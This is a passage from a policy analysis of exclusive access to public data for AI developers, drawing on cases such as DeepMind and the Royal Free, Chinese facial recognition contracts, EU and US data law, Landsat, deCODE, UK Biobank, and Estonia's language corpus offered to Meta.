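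*Medmarks* (2026) appears to contradict them, since medical training improved models on most of its health datasets. The results differ because *Medmarks* compared the same models before and after medical training, while *LiveMedBench* compared specialists with general models that were often much larger. *LiveMedBench* attributes the general models' lead to their size and varied training. In its tests, MedGemma, a fairly small medical model, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% scored by the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Specialist data seem to help any given model, though often less than a big increase in size.

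This should reassure an official dealing with a small specialist firm, since competitors could probably overtake it with a good general model. It is less reassuring when the company asking for access is a frontier developer, which could combine the records with the best general model available. *Medmarks* predicts further gains from that combination. These comparisons also don't directly test the value of exclusive hospital records. Specialist models often learn from narrow collections that rivals can also get, such as medical journals, so their mediocre results may be a poor guide to how a model trained on millions of private files would perform.

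Language data is probably easier to replace, as the Estonian Language Institute implies when it plays down its corpus's value to large developers.

### How quickly the records go stale

In the example, suppose the rival persuades other hospitals to supply 200,000 new records a year, while the holder gets no more. If old records stay useful, the rival needs 7.5 years to reach 1.6 million. By then the holder may have sold its product to most of the hospitals that want such a product.

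But many records lose value as doctors adopt new treatments, hospitals replace scanners, and officials revise diagnosis codes. Suppose that a record becomes useless after five years, and that both companies' initial records were spread evenly over the previous five. The holder now loses 320,000 useful records a year, while the rival gains a net 180,000. After only three years, each has 640,000.

If the hospital instead provides a live feed of new records, the rival never catches up. The holder always has 1.6 million fresh records, while the rival adds 200,000 a year until its oldest records start to expire, and levels off at one million. The rival's reducible error then stays about 15% higher than the holder's with b = 0.3, and about 5% higher with b = 0.1.

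Real records don't all lose their value at the same age, and a rival with better engineers could make up a 15% gap. Even so, based on this arithmetic, officials should probably worry more about a modest feed with no end date than about a large one-time copy. The Royal Free gave DeepMind both. It couldn't have stopped the feed without stopping Streams, but it could have barred DeepMind from training on the records.

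### Whether the learning carries over to other products

A company gains little market power from public records if what it learns from them is useful only to the public body that supplied them. Beraja and colleagues' study of Chinese facial recognition firms found that what the firms learned was also useful elsewhere.

Beraja and colleagues began with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and a list of 7,837 firms that made facial recognition software. They found that 1,095 of the firms had won at least one contract. Some contracts gave a firm access to large amounts of data. For example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million images of faces.

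The economists could not see which files each firm received, so they used cameras as a proxy. From 5,837 purchase contracts, they calculated how many high-resolution cameras per resident the authorities in each prefecture (a district below the province) had bought before the police signed with the firm. They classed a contract as data-rich if its prefecture was above the median. They chose cameras per resident because a dense network films the same people repeatedly, which makes better training data. Counting total cameras instead gave much the same result.

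The economists used a *triple-difference* design to estimate the effect of the data. They compared each firm's software releases before and after its first police contract, and compared firms that signed at different times to remove growth common to the whole industry. Because a police contract brings money, prestige and political connections as well as data, they also compared the change at firms with data-rich contracts against the change at firms with data-scarce ones. The difference between those changes should mostly reflect the data.

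After one year, the firms with data-rich contracts had released about one more commercial product than the others. After three years they had released 1.9 more, equal to 20.2% of their output before the contract, or about a third of what the other firms had added. With the margin of error, the three-year difference could be anywhere from roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. The gap did not widen steadily, and at eighteen months it was too small to distinguish from zero. The firms' government software grew even more, by 2.9 extra products, so their police work did not come at the expense of commercial work.

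Firms that won data-rich contracts had been releasing software at a similar pace to other contract winners before they signed, so their greater age and funding probably don't explain their later success. The result also held when the economists adjusted for the value of the contract, the wealth of the area and the tasks involved, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai or contracts in a firm's home province. The firms learned to handle large datasets better, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimate. Companies seem to have known the data were valuable, because more of them bid for data-rich contracts and they offered lower prices.

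The study is hard to generalise from, mainly because facial recognition is close to an ideal case for carry-over. It requires huge numbers of faces, private firms had no close substitute for police video, and a system that tracks people on a street needs little change to track shoppers in a store. The program the economists used to sort products by type of customer was also right only 72% of the time. Every firm in their main comparison had a police contract, so the results don't show what happened to firms without one. They warn in a footnote that giving data to particular firms could discourage others from entering the market, but they did not test this.

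Medical prediction models seem to transfer less well to new settings. In 2019 DeepMind published a kidney model trained on US Department of Veterans Affairs records of 703,782 adults. The model predicted 55.8% of kidney injuries in hospital up to 48 hours ahead, and 90.2% of those severe enough to need dialysis afterwards, with two false alerts for every true one. The department did not release the records to the public. If exclusive data reliably kept rivals out, one would expect to see it with a model like this.

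Yet other teams could work on the same problem. In the same month, *A simple real-time model for predicting acute kidney injury in hospitalized patients* (Simonov, Ugwuowo and colleagues, 2019) presented a simpler model, built from the records of 169,859 patients at three hospitals and designed to run inside a hospital's existing records system. Researchers at the University of Michigan later rebuilt parts of DeepMind's model using records of 278,813 stays in veterans' hospitals, so DeepMind's access was not exclusive even in practice. DeepMind's head start also did not lead quickly to a product. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*, the model was still not in widespread use in December 2022. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* (Madami, Amaoge and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field from this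 October, found no study that had tested the model's effect on the care of live patients.

The veterans' records also underrepresented women, who made up only 6.38% of the patients (about 45,000 people). DeepMind acknowledged that the model was less accurate for them. The Michigan team found the same weakness in their reconstruction, which achieved an AUC of about 84% for men and 71% for women for the most severe stage of kidney injury.

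University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes an attempt to fix this. The researchers added 10 small decision trees, trained on Michigan's more balanced mix of patients, to the 160 in the rebuilt model. The extended model performed better for both sexes at Michigan, but the gap between men and women widened among veterans. The researchers suspected that veterans' hospitals treat women differently from men, which more records from elsewhere would not correct. DeepMind's original model was a neural network, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

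Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, which tested a kidney model across six American health systems. The model's accuracy was likely to fall in a new system because patients' risk factors differed from place to place.

In the learning curve, *n* should therefore count only records from patients similar to those the tool will serve. A company with a million records from London may have almost none that help in rural Wales, which limits how far one deal can entrench it. To adapt the tool to each hospital, the company needs enough local records, which that hospital controls. If hospitals supply those records only to the company that already has the largest model, they could unintentionally turn its local lead into a national one.

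### When privacy law strengthens the lead

Privacy law can make a lead in data hard for competitors to close. Zhang and colleagues name strict privacy rules as one of two main reasons why AI developers have made so little use of health records. Hospitals can't publish the records, so a company that wants them must negotiate with whoever holds them.

A rival that wants to repeat a company's training has to find a willing hospital and a legal ground for using the hospital's data. In England, it also needs explicit consent or section 251 approval if the records are identifiable. A large company can pay lawyers and wait for access more easily than a start-up can.

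Regulators can widen the first company's lead by tightening a rule after that company has benefited from it. If DeepMind had trained a commercial model on the Royal Free's records before the National Data Guardian rejected the direct care argument, it would have had a model that no competitor could lawfully build the same way. There is no sign that DeepMind did this. A regulator who closes such a route should still find out what earlier users have kept, such as trained models, as well as whether they have deleted the records.

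Defenders of strict privacy rules can fairly reply that the law exists to protect patients, whoever gains from it commercially. A leaked diagnosis does the patient just as much harm if the company that leaked it has competitors. Loosening the rules to help smaller firms would give more companies copies of the records, and some of them would have weaker security than Google. Patients who objected to DeepMind having their records would hardly have been reassured if the hospital had also sent the records to Amazon.

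Privacy law can also limit what the company with access gains. A data processor may not use records for its own purposes, and a public body can reinforce that by contract, as the NHS does by banning training on data from its national platform. If everyone obeys such a rule, the company learns nothing from the records that it could use against competitors.

Weaker privacy rules might bring faster progress in AI. Beraja and colleagues ask whether surveillance states, and societies that care less about privacy, could have an advantage in developing AI, but they leave the question open. They also count threats to privacy and civil liberties among the costs of the policies they study. Their results support valuing public data but give little reason to collect more of it.

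Defenders of strict rules are right about most cases, because privacy law rarely forces a hospital to choose a single company. Several companies could meet the law's conditions, and the exclusivity usually comes from the hospital's decision to invite only one. An official worried about monopoly can therefore leave the privacy rules alone and either invite more companies or forbid every company to keep a model trained on the records. Protecting privacy and preventing monopoly do conflict when the records are so sensitive, or so expensive to prepare, that the public body can supervise only one company properly. It then has to decide whether any return would justify giving that company a head start.

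## Deciding whether to grant exclusivity, and for what return

Before a public body offers one company early access to its data, it needs to know whether the offer would be lawful. EU law bans most exclusive deals over public data, and US law bans them for anything a federal agency publishes. But both sets of rules often fail to cover the records AI developers most want.

### What EU law allows

The EU has two laws on exclusive access to public data. The Open Data Directive of 2019 covers data that a public body can release to anyone, such as maps and weather readings. The Data Governance Act of 2022 covers data that someone has a right to protect, such as patient records, trade secrets and answers to official surveys.

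Article 12 of the directive forbids public bodies to grant exclusive rights over their documents unless exclusivity is necessary to provide a service in the public interest. In that case, the public body must publish the deal online at least two months before it starts and check at least every three years that the reason for exclusivity still holds. The directive sets no maximum length for these deals. Because scanning museum and library collections is expensive, a separate rule allows a company that pays for the scanning to keep exclusive rights, generally for up to 10 years.

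The Data Governance Act is stricter, limiting exclusive rights to 12 months even for deals that qualify for its general-interest exception. The contract must end when the right does (Article 4, Prighter's copy). Public bodies had until 24 December 2024 to end older deals that did not meet the conditions. A year is short for medical AI, since DeepMind and Moorfields, for example, took about two years from announcing their project to publishing results.

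The Act's gaps go beyond the institutions it excludes. It regulates *re-use*, which the official text on EUR-Lex defines as use for purposes other than the one for which the public body produced the data. A company that handles hospital records to help the hospital treat its patients is arguably not re-using them. Article 4 may therefore not apply to a software contract like the one for Streams, even if the contract gives one supplier exclusive access. The Act also doesn't oblige public bodies to share anything, so a hospital can refuse every company that asks. Because the ban concerns rights over the data, a hospital can probably let a company own the model it trains, as long as other companies can get the same records.

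### The plan to merge the EU rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would simplify much of the EU's digital law. It would move both sets of rules into a third law, the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May 2026, keeps the 12-month limit for protected data and the usual 10-year limit for cultural collections. It would also require public bodies to publish any arrangement that could reasonably be expected to restrict access for others, even if it grants no exclusive right. That duty applies only to open data. For patient records, the draft bans such arrangements but doesn't require public bodies to publish them, so a hospital might never announce that it had invited only one company, and rivals unaware of the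 deal couldn't challenge it.

A rival that did find out could ask for the same data. Under the draft, the public body would have to answer within three months, give reasons for a refusal and accept review by an impartial body such as the national competition authority. Universities and research organisations would be exempt from this procedure.

The draft would also require fees for protected data to reflect costs such as anonymising the records and running the secure environment. A public body could charge very large companies more, but only enough to cover the cost of collecting and producing the data plus a reasonable return. Start-ups could pay less or nothing. A hospital bound by these rules could not auction its scans to the highest bidder. The higher charge for very large companies is fair to taxpayers, but a company the size of Google could easily afford it, so it would do little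 to prevent entrenchment.

The Commission wanted to go beyond surcharges and let public bodies set special licence terms for very large companies, a change that had received little attention, according to Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus*. Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain, objects that open data works because everyone gets the same permissions. Its *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026) proposes charging big companies for bulk downloads and leaving the licence unchanged. Several political groups in the European Parliament have tabled amendments to delete the special terms, according to *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026) by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek open-technology organisation.

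Parliament's lead negotiators, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, want a firmer limit on cultural deals. Their draft of June 2026 replaces the words "in general" with a flat maximum of 10 years, or five for technology companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers. It would still allow a renewal if the public body could show it was strictly necessary. Communia wants no renewals, and estimates that 2 million out-of-copyright books are currently under exclusive deals.

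The bill is still some way from becoming law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but talks between the institutions can't start until Parliament has agreed its own, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members had tabled more than 1,800 amendments in the lead committees alone, ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reports. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's negotiations have paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The May draft would give public bodies 18 months after publication before the new chapter applied, so the current rules will probably last until at least mid-2028.

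### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Re-use of Public Sector Information Regulations 2015 contain much the same ban on exclusive deals as the directive, with the same three-yearly review and 10-year norm for cultural collections. They do not cover information that a public body could withhold under freedom of information law, which includes patient records. The Data Governance Act began to apply after Britain had left the EU, so no equivalent British statute forbids an exclusive deal over health records. The main protection is the government's 2019 instruction to NHS bodies not to give anyone sole access to raw data. Ministers can change such an instruction without a vote in Parliament.

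Since 1995, section 3506 of title 44 of the US Code has barred federal agencies from any "exclusive, restricted, or other distribution arrangement" that interferes with timely and equitable public access to public information. Agencies also can't charge more than the cost of dissemination or collect royalties when someone resells the information. Congress can authorise exceptions by statute.

The bar applies only to public information, defined as what an agency discloses or makes available to the public. It did not cover the veterans' records that DeepMind used for its kidney model, because those records were never public. It also does not apply to states and cities.

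China regulates exclusivity instead of banning it. Under trial rules that took effect in March 2025, a government body can authorise an operator to process public data and sell the resulting products. The body must choose the operator through a competitive process, and the term should in principle not exceed five years. The operator may not use its position to develop further products from those it has already delivered. Separate pricing rules require some products for public governance and welfare to be free, and limit the fees for commercial ones.

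These rules are based on the principle that whoever controls the source shouldn't also compete downstream. They don't seem to cover the advantage that Beraja and colleagues measured, which facial recognition firms gained by learning from police video under ordinary government contracts.

| Rule | Longest exclusive right | Important data it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU Open Data Directive, Article 12 | No fixed limit for a public-interest service; generally 10 years for cultural digitisation | Confidential records, including patient files |
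| EU Data Governance Act, Article 4 | 12 months | Data held by state-owned companies, broadcasters, and cultural and educational bodies; national security data; arguably, data handled to provide the public body's own service |
| UK 2015 regulations | As in the directive | Anything exempt from freedom of information law, including patient files |
| US Code, title 44, section 3506 | None, unless a statute allows it | Anything the agency has not made public; state and city data |
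| China's 2025 trial rules | Five years in principle | Probably data that a contractor handles under an ordinary service contract |

### When competition law can force a holder to share

A rival whose case these rules don't cover might turn to competition law, which the Data Governance Act does not affect. The classic European case concerned data on television schedules. In the 1980s the broadcasters whose programmes reached Irish viewers each published their own weekly listings and refused to license them to Magill, a publisher that wanted to print a single guide to all the channels. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice upheld an order to license the listings, because they were indispensable to a guide that viewers wanted and nobody offered, and because the refusal shut out all competition without good reason.

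Few AI developers could meet that test. A company that wanted a hospital's scans would have to show that it couldn't build a competing product without them, but it can often get scans from another hospital. A company seeking access to a national database with no equivalent would have a much stronger case.

There is a further obstacle if the state holds the data. In 2012 the court ruled on Austria's business register, which a firm called Compass-Datenbank wanted to re-use. It held that a public authority is not acting as a business when it collects data that companies must report by law and stops others from re-using it, so competition law did not apply. A hospital could probably make a similar argument about records it collects while treating patients, but a company that received those records could not.

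Competition law may be more useful against a platform than against a dataset. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over Android Auto, Google's software for cars. It held that a dominant company that has opened its platform to outside developers can break the law by refusing one of them access, even if that developer could survive without it. A company that ran a hospital's data platform and invited other firms to build on it could face the same claim.

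American courts are more reluctant to order sharing. The Supreme Court said in a 2004 telephone case, *Verizon v. Trinko*, that even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with. Judges can still order sharing as a remedy once they have found a violation. In 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search data, about five years after the government sued. Magill's publisher waited about nine years for its final ruling. A start-up is unlikely to last that long, so the public body should settle competitors' access to the data before it signs.

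### Landsat: one seller for public images

Landsat is a series of American satellites that have photographed the Earth's land since 1972. In 1984 Congress passed a law to turn the programme over to private business, and the following year the government gave EOSAT, a joint venture of Hughes Aircraft and RCA, the right to sell the images.

EOSAT was an exclusive seller, but the law required it to offer unprocessed images to all buyers on the same terms, so no customer got a private advantage. The price of an image still rose from about $650 to as much as $4,400, and many university researchers stopped buying. The company also had little reason to photograph places where it expected no customers, so the archive has gaps that nobody can fill.

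The arrangement failed commercially too. Sales fell far short of the cost of new satellites, and EOSAT depended on subsidies that Congress was slow to pay. In 1992 Congress passed a law to return the programme to the government, and in 1993 Landsat 6 failed to reach orbit. After Landsat 7 launched in 1999, the US Geological Survey sold its images for about $600 each.

In 2008 the Survey made the whole archive free. Its best year for sales had been 2001, when it sold about 25,000 images, which at $600 each would have brought in at most $15 million. It distributed more than a million images in 2009 and over two million in 2010. In a later study, economists at the Survey asked users what the images were worth to them and estimated the benefit in 2017 at about $3.4 billion. Such estimates tend to be high because nobody has to pay the amount they name, but even a tenth of that figure would be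 more than 20 times the lost sales.

The price cut explains only part of the hundredfold rise. Faster internet connections and cheaper computers made it practical to analyse thousands of images at once, and people download free files that they never open. The rise also followed a cut from the $600 charged by a public seller, not from EOSAT's $4,400. Still, the rise came within two years of the images becoming free, too quickly for computers alone to explain.

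Evidence also suggests that open images help newcomers. The economist Abhishek Nagaraj studied gold exploration from 1950 to 1990, comparing regions that got usable Landsat images early with regions that got them later because of cloud cover and technical faults. Significant gold discoveries nearly doubled once a region had been mapped, and the share made by smaller, newer firms rose from about 10% to 25%. Large mining companies could already pay for their own aerial surveys, so cheap public images helped their smaller rivals most. This suggests that an exclusive licence can do harm beyond the price that buyers pay, because it may prevent some competitors from ever appearing.

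### Iceland and deCODE

Iceland's experiment was bolder, because the licence holder would have controlled the data and could also have used them in its own research. In December 1998 parliament passed an act allowing one company to build a database from the whole population's health records. Good medical archives, detailed family trees and a population of fewer than 300,000 made the country unusually attractive for finding genes that cause disease.

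In January 2000 the government gave the 12-year licence to deCODE, a company founded by the Icelandic neurologist Kári Stefánsson. DeCODE would pay the whole cost of building the database, plus 70 million krónur a year to the state (about $1 million at the time) and 6% of its annual profit up to another 70 million. The health ministry would get statistics from the database free. The cash was modest compared with the cost of building the database. The government was mainly buying investment, skilled jobs and a database it couldn't afford itself.

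The act presumed consent, so Icelanders who objected had to opt out. About 20,000 did, roughly 7% of the population. Many doctors also opposed the plan because it would have required them to hand over what patients had told them in confidence. The company needed agreements with hospitals and approval of its security from the data protection authority, and these negotiations went on for years.

A young woman, Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, then asked the health authorities to keep her dead father's records out. They refused, because the act let people opt out only for themselves. In November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. It accepted that her father's records could reveal information about her inherited traits. It also found that encrypting the identity numbers was not enough, because someone could recognise a patient from a combination of details such as age, home town, marital status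 and diagnosis. The act left too much of the protection to officials and so fell short of the constitution's guarantee of privacy.

DeCODE never built the database. The project was already stuck before the ruling that is usually blamed, with no data flowing nearly four years after the licence was granted.

DeCODE became one of the world's leading genetics companies anyway. It asked Icelanders to volunteer their DNA and explicitly consent to the use of their medical data, and well over half of adults eventually took part. The American drug company Amgen bought deCODE in 2012 for $415 million.

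The exclusive licence thus turned out to be unnecessary for the research that was meant to justify it. It produced almost nothing except a long national quarrel, which probably lost the company some goodwill that it later had to win back. Yet deCODE still became the only company with data of this kind on most Icelanders. A competitor could legally recruit the same volunteers, but it would be starting a quarter of a century late. A ban on legal exclusivity would not have prevented this, and only a requirement to let other researchers use the data might have.

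### A head start in return for sequencing

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data and samples from 500,000 British volunteers, is the best example of limited exclusivity that worked. It had the blood samples but not the money to sequence everyone's DNA.

The American company Regeneron began with the exome, the small part of the genome that contains instructions for making proteins. In January 2018 it announced that five other drug companies would join it, each committing $10 million to speed up the work. In return, the companies could use the results exclusively for six to twelve months. After that, UK Biobank would make the data available to any approved researcher.

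A second project sequenced whole genomes and cost £200 million. The British government's research agency and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid £50 million each. Four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) paid the other £100 million in return for nine months of exclusive access. UK Biobank released the full set of genomes to researchers worldwide in November 2023. DeCODE did part of the sequencing, this time as a contractor.

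Three things kept this head start from becoming entrenched. The companies shared it with competitors, so no single firm got ahead of the industry. It ended automatically, without renegotiation. And the sequences went back into the common collection, where they were more useful to everyone than the original samples.

The exclusive access the companies paid for still had value, because a drug company can file patents on a promising gene target in nine months, and a patent lasts about 20 years. The advantage can therefore outlast the exclusive access. In this case, though, many teams had the data at once, and most drugs fail for reasons unrelated to who saw the genome first. An AI developer, by contrast, could train a model during those nine months and keep selling it indefinitely, although competitors could train their own as soon as the period ended.

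### Free use of the finished tool

Moorfields Eye Hospital's return was free use of any approved product that resulted from its research with DeepMind. Its clinicians could use the product for five years at all of the trust's roughly 30 sites, which served about 300,000 patients a year.

In 2018 the team reported that its system, after training on fewer than 15,000 scans, recommended the right referral for 94% of patients, as accurately as leading specialists. But the system still needed approval as a medical device, and several years later it had not entered routine care, so the right to use it free had so far been worth nothing.

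The hospital's other return, control of the cleaned scans, proved more durable. Its researchers used the hospital's image archive for further work, including RETFound, a general model for eye images trained on 1.6 million images, which they published in 2023 and let other researchers download. Unlike a free licence for a company's product, control over an improved dataset is useful even if the company never finishes the product.

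Free use also makes the hospital dependent on the tool. By the time it has to start paying, after five years, it has trained its staff on the tool and built clinics around it. A hospital that accepts this kind of return should agree the later price in advance, while it can still refuse the deal.

### Shares in the company

Sensyne Health, a British company that analysed anonymised NHS records for drug research, offered hospitals a share of the profits. When it joined the London stock market in August 2018, three NHS trusts held shares worth about £5 million each at the opening price of 175p. The trusts were also due a 4% royalty on revenue from discoveries made with their data. More trusts signed similar deals later.

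The arrangement with Sensyne looked like a good answer to a common complaint, that hospitals give their data away and companies keep the profits. But the company spent far more than it earned. By the end of 2021 it was running out of cash and looking for a buyer, and in early 2022 it needed emergency funding from its investors. Its shares lost nearly all their value, and it left the stock market that year and later became Arcturis Data.

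The trusts lost paper wealth, not cash, but they had supplied data for the shares, and a fee paid in 2018 would have kept its value. Shares make a public body's return depend on things that have little to do with its data, such as how well the company manages its cash. A trust with one such holding can't spread the risk as an investment fund can.

A hospital or other public body that owns shares in a data company also has a reason to refuse the company's competitors access, because it gains when the company beats them. A small stake is unlikely to change its decisions, but it should still let people who don't stand to gain from the shares decide who else gets the data. Royalties are a little better because they depend on sales, though a company that never sells anything pays none.

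### One licence at £5 million or four at £2 million

Suppose one company offers a British hospital group £5 million for exclusive use of a set of scans, or four companies offer £2 million each for non-exclusive licences. The figures are invented, but the difference between them is realistic, because each non-exclusive buyer expects to face competitors and so offers less.

The four licences bring in £8 million in fees, £3 million more than the exclusive one. The gap grows if the hospital also wants a working tool. Suppose a tool would be worth £10 million to its patients and staff, several tools would do no more good than one, and each company has an independent 50% chance of delivering one.

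| | One exclusive licence | Four ordinary licences |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | £5m | £8m |
| Chance that at least one company delivers | 50% | 94% |
| Expected value of the tool | £5m | £9.4m |
| Expected total | £10m | £17.4m |
| Expected total if the first company fails | £5m | £16.8m |

If the exclusive holder fails, the hospital has £5 million and no tool. With four licences, if the same company failed, there would still be an 88% chance that at least one of the other three succeeded. The exclusive holder's failure therefore leaves the hospital nearly £12 million worse off than it would be with four licences, far more than the difference in fees. An exclusive bid would have to reach about £12.4 million to match the four licences.

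These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the scans are too poor to train a good model, all four companies will fail, and the second option is better only by £3 million in fees. If only two companies want ordinary licences, fees fall to £4 million and the expected total to £11.5 million, barely ahead of exclusivity. If only one does, the hospital should take the £5 million, provided the exclusive right is short, because it would have only one partner anyway.

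A higher exclusive bid isn't necessarily better either. A company bids more for exclusivity because it expects to charge more without competitors, and its customers will include the hospitals that supplied the data. If exclusivity lets the company charge those hospitals £1 million a year more, they will have paid back the £5 million in five years. A finance director who counts only the fee will miss this cost, especially if other hospitals pay the higher prices.

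The hospital can reduce its losses by writing the contract so that exclusivity ends automatically if the company misses a deadline, such as producing a working prototype within nine months. It should also take most of the money at the start, because a payment due on delivery won't arrive if the company fails to deliver, which is when the hospital needs it.

### The best case for exclusivity

Raw public data are usually messy. Hospitals code the same illness in different ways, scans have missing labels, and old archives sit on paper or in obsolete formats. Somebody has to pay to clean the data before anyone can train a model on them. If every competitor can use the cleaned data the next day, no company has much reason to pay, and the data may sit unused for years. In that case, refusing on principle to favour one company leaves the public with no product from any of them.

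In the pricing example, suppose that cleaning the data costs £4 million, and that the exclusive bidder would pay this on top of the fee while ordinary buyers would not. With four buyers, the hospital can pay for the cleaning itself and still make more without exclusivity, £13.4 million against £10 million. With two buyers, its expected total falls to £7.5 million, and exclusivity brings in more. The argument for exclusivity is therefore strongest when data are expensive to prepare and few companies want them.

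Real cases only partly support the argument for exclusivity. The best example in its favour is the digitisation of library books. Companies paid to scan collections that libraries could not afford to scan, and the law allows exclusivity so that companies can recover the cost. The problem was how long the exclusivity lasted. Communia argues that exclusivity has served its purpose once the agreed period ends, so there is no reason to renew it.

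Landsat is a poor argument for exclusivity, because EOSAT didn't make enough from its right to sell the images to pay for the next satellites. The government had to fund them, as it had funded the satellites that took the images EOSAT was selling. In Iceland, deCODE did promise to pay for everything, but its licence never produced a database, and the company funded its volunteer research without the database. DeepMind helped prepare Moorfields' scans without any exclusive right to them, because keeping the algorithms was enough of a reward.

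UK Biobank shows that the argument has some force, but also that a short period of exclusivity can be enough. Four drug companies paid £100 million towards sequencing in return for nine months of shared exclusive access. They might have paid without any head start, since they also wanted the data to exist, but nobody tested this. Public and charitable money covered half the cost, which made the companies' share easier to justify.

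A company that says it needs exclusivity to recover its costs should be able to show the public body what those costs are. If cleaning the data costs £4 million and the company expects to earn £2 million a year from its head start, two years of exclusivity will cover the cost, and cost recovery doesn't justify a request for ten. In the EU, the 12-month limit on protected data would let the company recover only half, so the public body would have to pay for part of the cleaning itself or find several companies to share the bill. Either way, it should insist on getting the cleaned data back, as the directive already requires for digitised cultural collections. Otherwise the first company will have the only clean copy, and the next company to ask will have to repeat the work.

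## Offering data to every developer on the same terms: Estonia

A public body can avoid favouring one AI developer by offering its data to all of them on the same terms. Estonia, a country of just over 1.3 million people, does this with its national language corpus, which it has offered to Meta and other developers. Estonia is also known for X-Road, a largely unrelated system through which public and private databases exchange records. Organisations use X-Road to look up facts they need to provide a service, and it does not supply datasets for training.

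### How X-Road handles a request

Suppose a city office needs a resident's address from the population register to decide on a benefit. The city's software sends a request to the city's Security Server, its gateway to X-Road. The gateway signs the request with the city's digital key, logs it, and sends it to the register's gateway over an encrypted connection in which both gateways prove their identity. The register's gateway checks the signature, logs the request and passes it to the register, which sends the address back the same way, signed with its own key. If any check fails, the exchange stops and the city gets an error message. According to the X-Road documentation, no central office relays the messages or sees what is in them.

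The register keeps its database, decides who may query it, and sends the city one address. Each side keeps its own log. The software comes from NIIS, a Nordic institute. According to NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained*, outsiders cannot read a gateway's log, and the gateway's owner can choose to log messages without their contents.

X-Road can't control what the city does with the address afterwards. That depends on the law and on agreements between the two organisations. Estonia's National Audit Office found that the system was generally reliable, but that several members had not signed such agreements or had not checked the information security of private institutions that joined.

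Estonians can see who has looked at their records in the Data Tracker on the state portal, eesti.ee. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* page explains that the authority supplies a common protocol, but the owner of each register has to build the service that reports its lookups. Citizens can't see lookups in a register whose owner hasn't built this service. If someone's forum comments are in the language corpus, the tracker also can't show them which companies have trained on those comments.

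X-Road's design makes entrenchment less likely. A company that wanted to train a model on the population register would get only the answers the register's operator had agreed to provide, which is a poor way to collect training data. And because every organisation keeps its own database, no supplier runs a platform that holds everybody's records. But an office can still be locked in to the firm that built its database.

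### The announcement about Meta

The University of Tartu began collecting texts for the corpus in 1998, and the Estonian Language Institute now coordinates the work. The texts include news, forum comments, academic papers, fiction and EU legislation. Researchers have tagged each word with its type and grammatical behaviour. Language software used to need these tags, but large language models can learn from raw text.

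On 5 February 2025 Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, met representatives of Meta. The next day the ministry announced that Estonia would make almost 4 billion words available to the company, ERR News reported. The ministry described Meta as the second developer of large language models to get access and said that others could have it too.

Pakosta defended the arrangement on the radio that morning. Asked how much Meta was paying, she replied that this was not the point. She said Estonia's interest in "our agreement" was for Meta to build Estonian into all its applications. By evening the ministry had changed the title of its press release to describe Meta as only "interested in using" the corpus. It also told the newspaper *Postimees* that it had not made a separate deal with Meta.

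Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, gave a fuller explanation the following week. He told ERR News that national programmes set the same conditions for everyone using the corpus, and that the state had no mechanism for selling it. Meta hadn't needed to lobby for the data, because the institute and the ministry had spent years trying to persuade the company to take it.

Most of these statements are compatible. The slides Pakosta presented to a parliamentary committee in May 2025, *Tehisaru võimekuse arendamisest eesti keele ja kultuuri alal*, list the corpus's licence as CC BY 4.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use a work, even commercially, if they credit the source. A company can accept that licence without signing anything, so the ministry could truthfully deny having a separate deal. Tanel Alumäe, who heads a language technology laboratory at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech),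 said in TalTech's *The capabilities of large language models have left linguists astounded* (2025) that the data were already public.

According to the same slides, Meta got access to the whole corpus, including the fiction "for research purposes". Because Meta received the fiction for a stated purpose, it was not simply downloading open data. Pakosta didn't specify whether other companies could have the fiction on the same terms. If they couldn't, Meta had a small practical advantage.

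An open licence also limits the government's choice of partners. Pakosta said on the radio that she would meet the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but that Estonia viewed countries with different values and legal systems differently. CC BY 4.0 applies equally to developers from every country, so DeepSeek and Meta may both use whatever Estonia has published under it.

### The publishers' objection

Tavast estimated that about 60% of the corpus came from the media, which would be more than 2 billion words. In News Media Europe's *Open data of the Estonian language and META* (2025), a publishers' association asked Pakosta to reconsider the decision, or at least suspend it until she had agreed a framework with the rights holders. It also asked what legal basis the state had for giving their work to Meta, what safeguards the state had agreed, and how it would pay for any content it had already handed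 over without permission.

Tavast had said that copyright doesn't cover daily news. That answers only part of the objection, because Pakosta acknowledged in her slides that some of the corpus, including articles, was under copyright. She also acknowledged there that the corpus contained personal data. In February she had denied that the state was handing Estonians' data to American companies.

The government relied on two exceptions in copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Research institutions may copy works for this purpose without permission if they have lawful access to them. Companies may also mine texts unless the rights holder has opted out, for example through robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that automated visitors should not access. The ministry found that Estonian media companies had blocked particular firms but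 had not opted out of mining in general. The publisher Postimees Grupp, for instance, barred the Russian company Yandex.

Not opting out is a weak form of permission. A newspaper that put its articles online in 2010 had no reason to opt out of an exception that the EU created in 2019. It is also unclear whether an institute that has copied texts for research may pass them to a company. Nele Nisu, in charge of data law and policy at the institute, listed this among the main legal problems at a meeting in October 2025, according to minutes from the Estonian Academy of Sciences (Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia, 2025). The state can offer equal access only to texts it has the right to share, and in February 2025 it had not established which texts those were.

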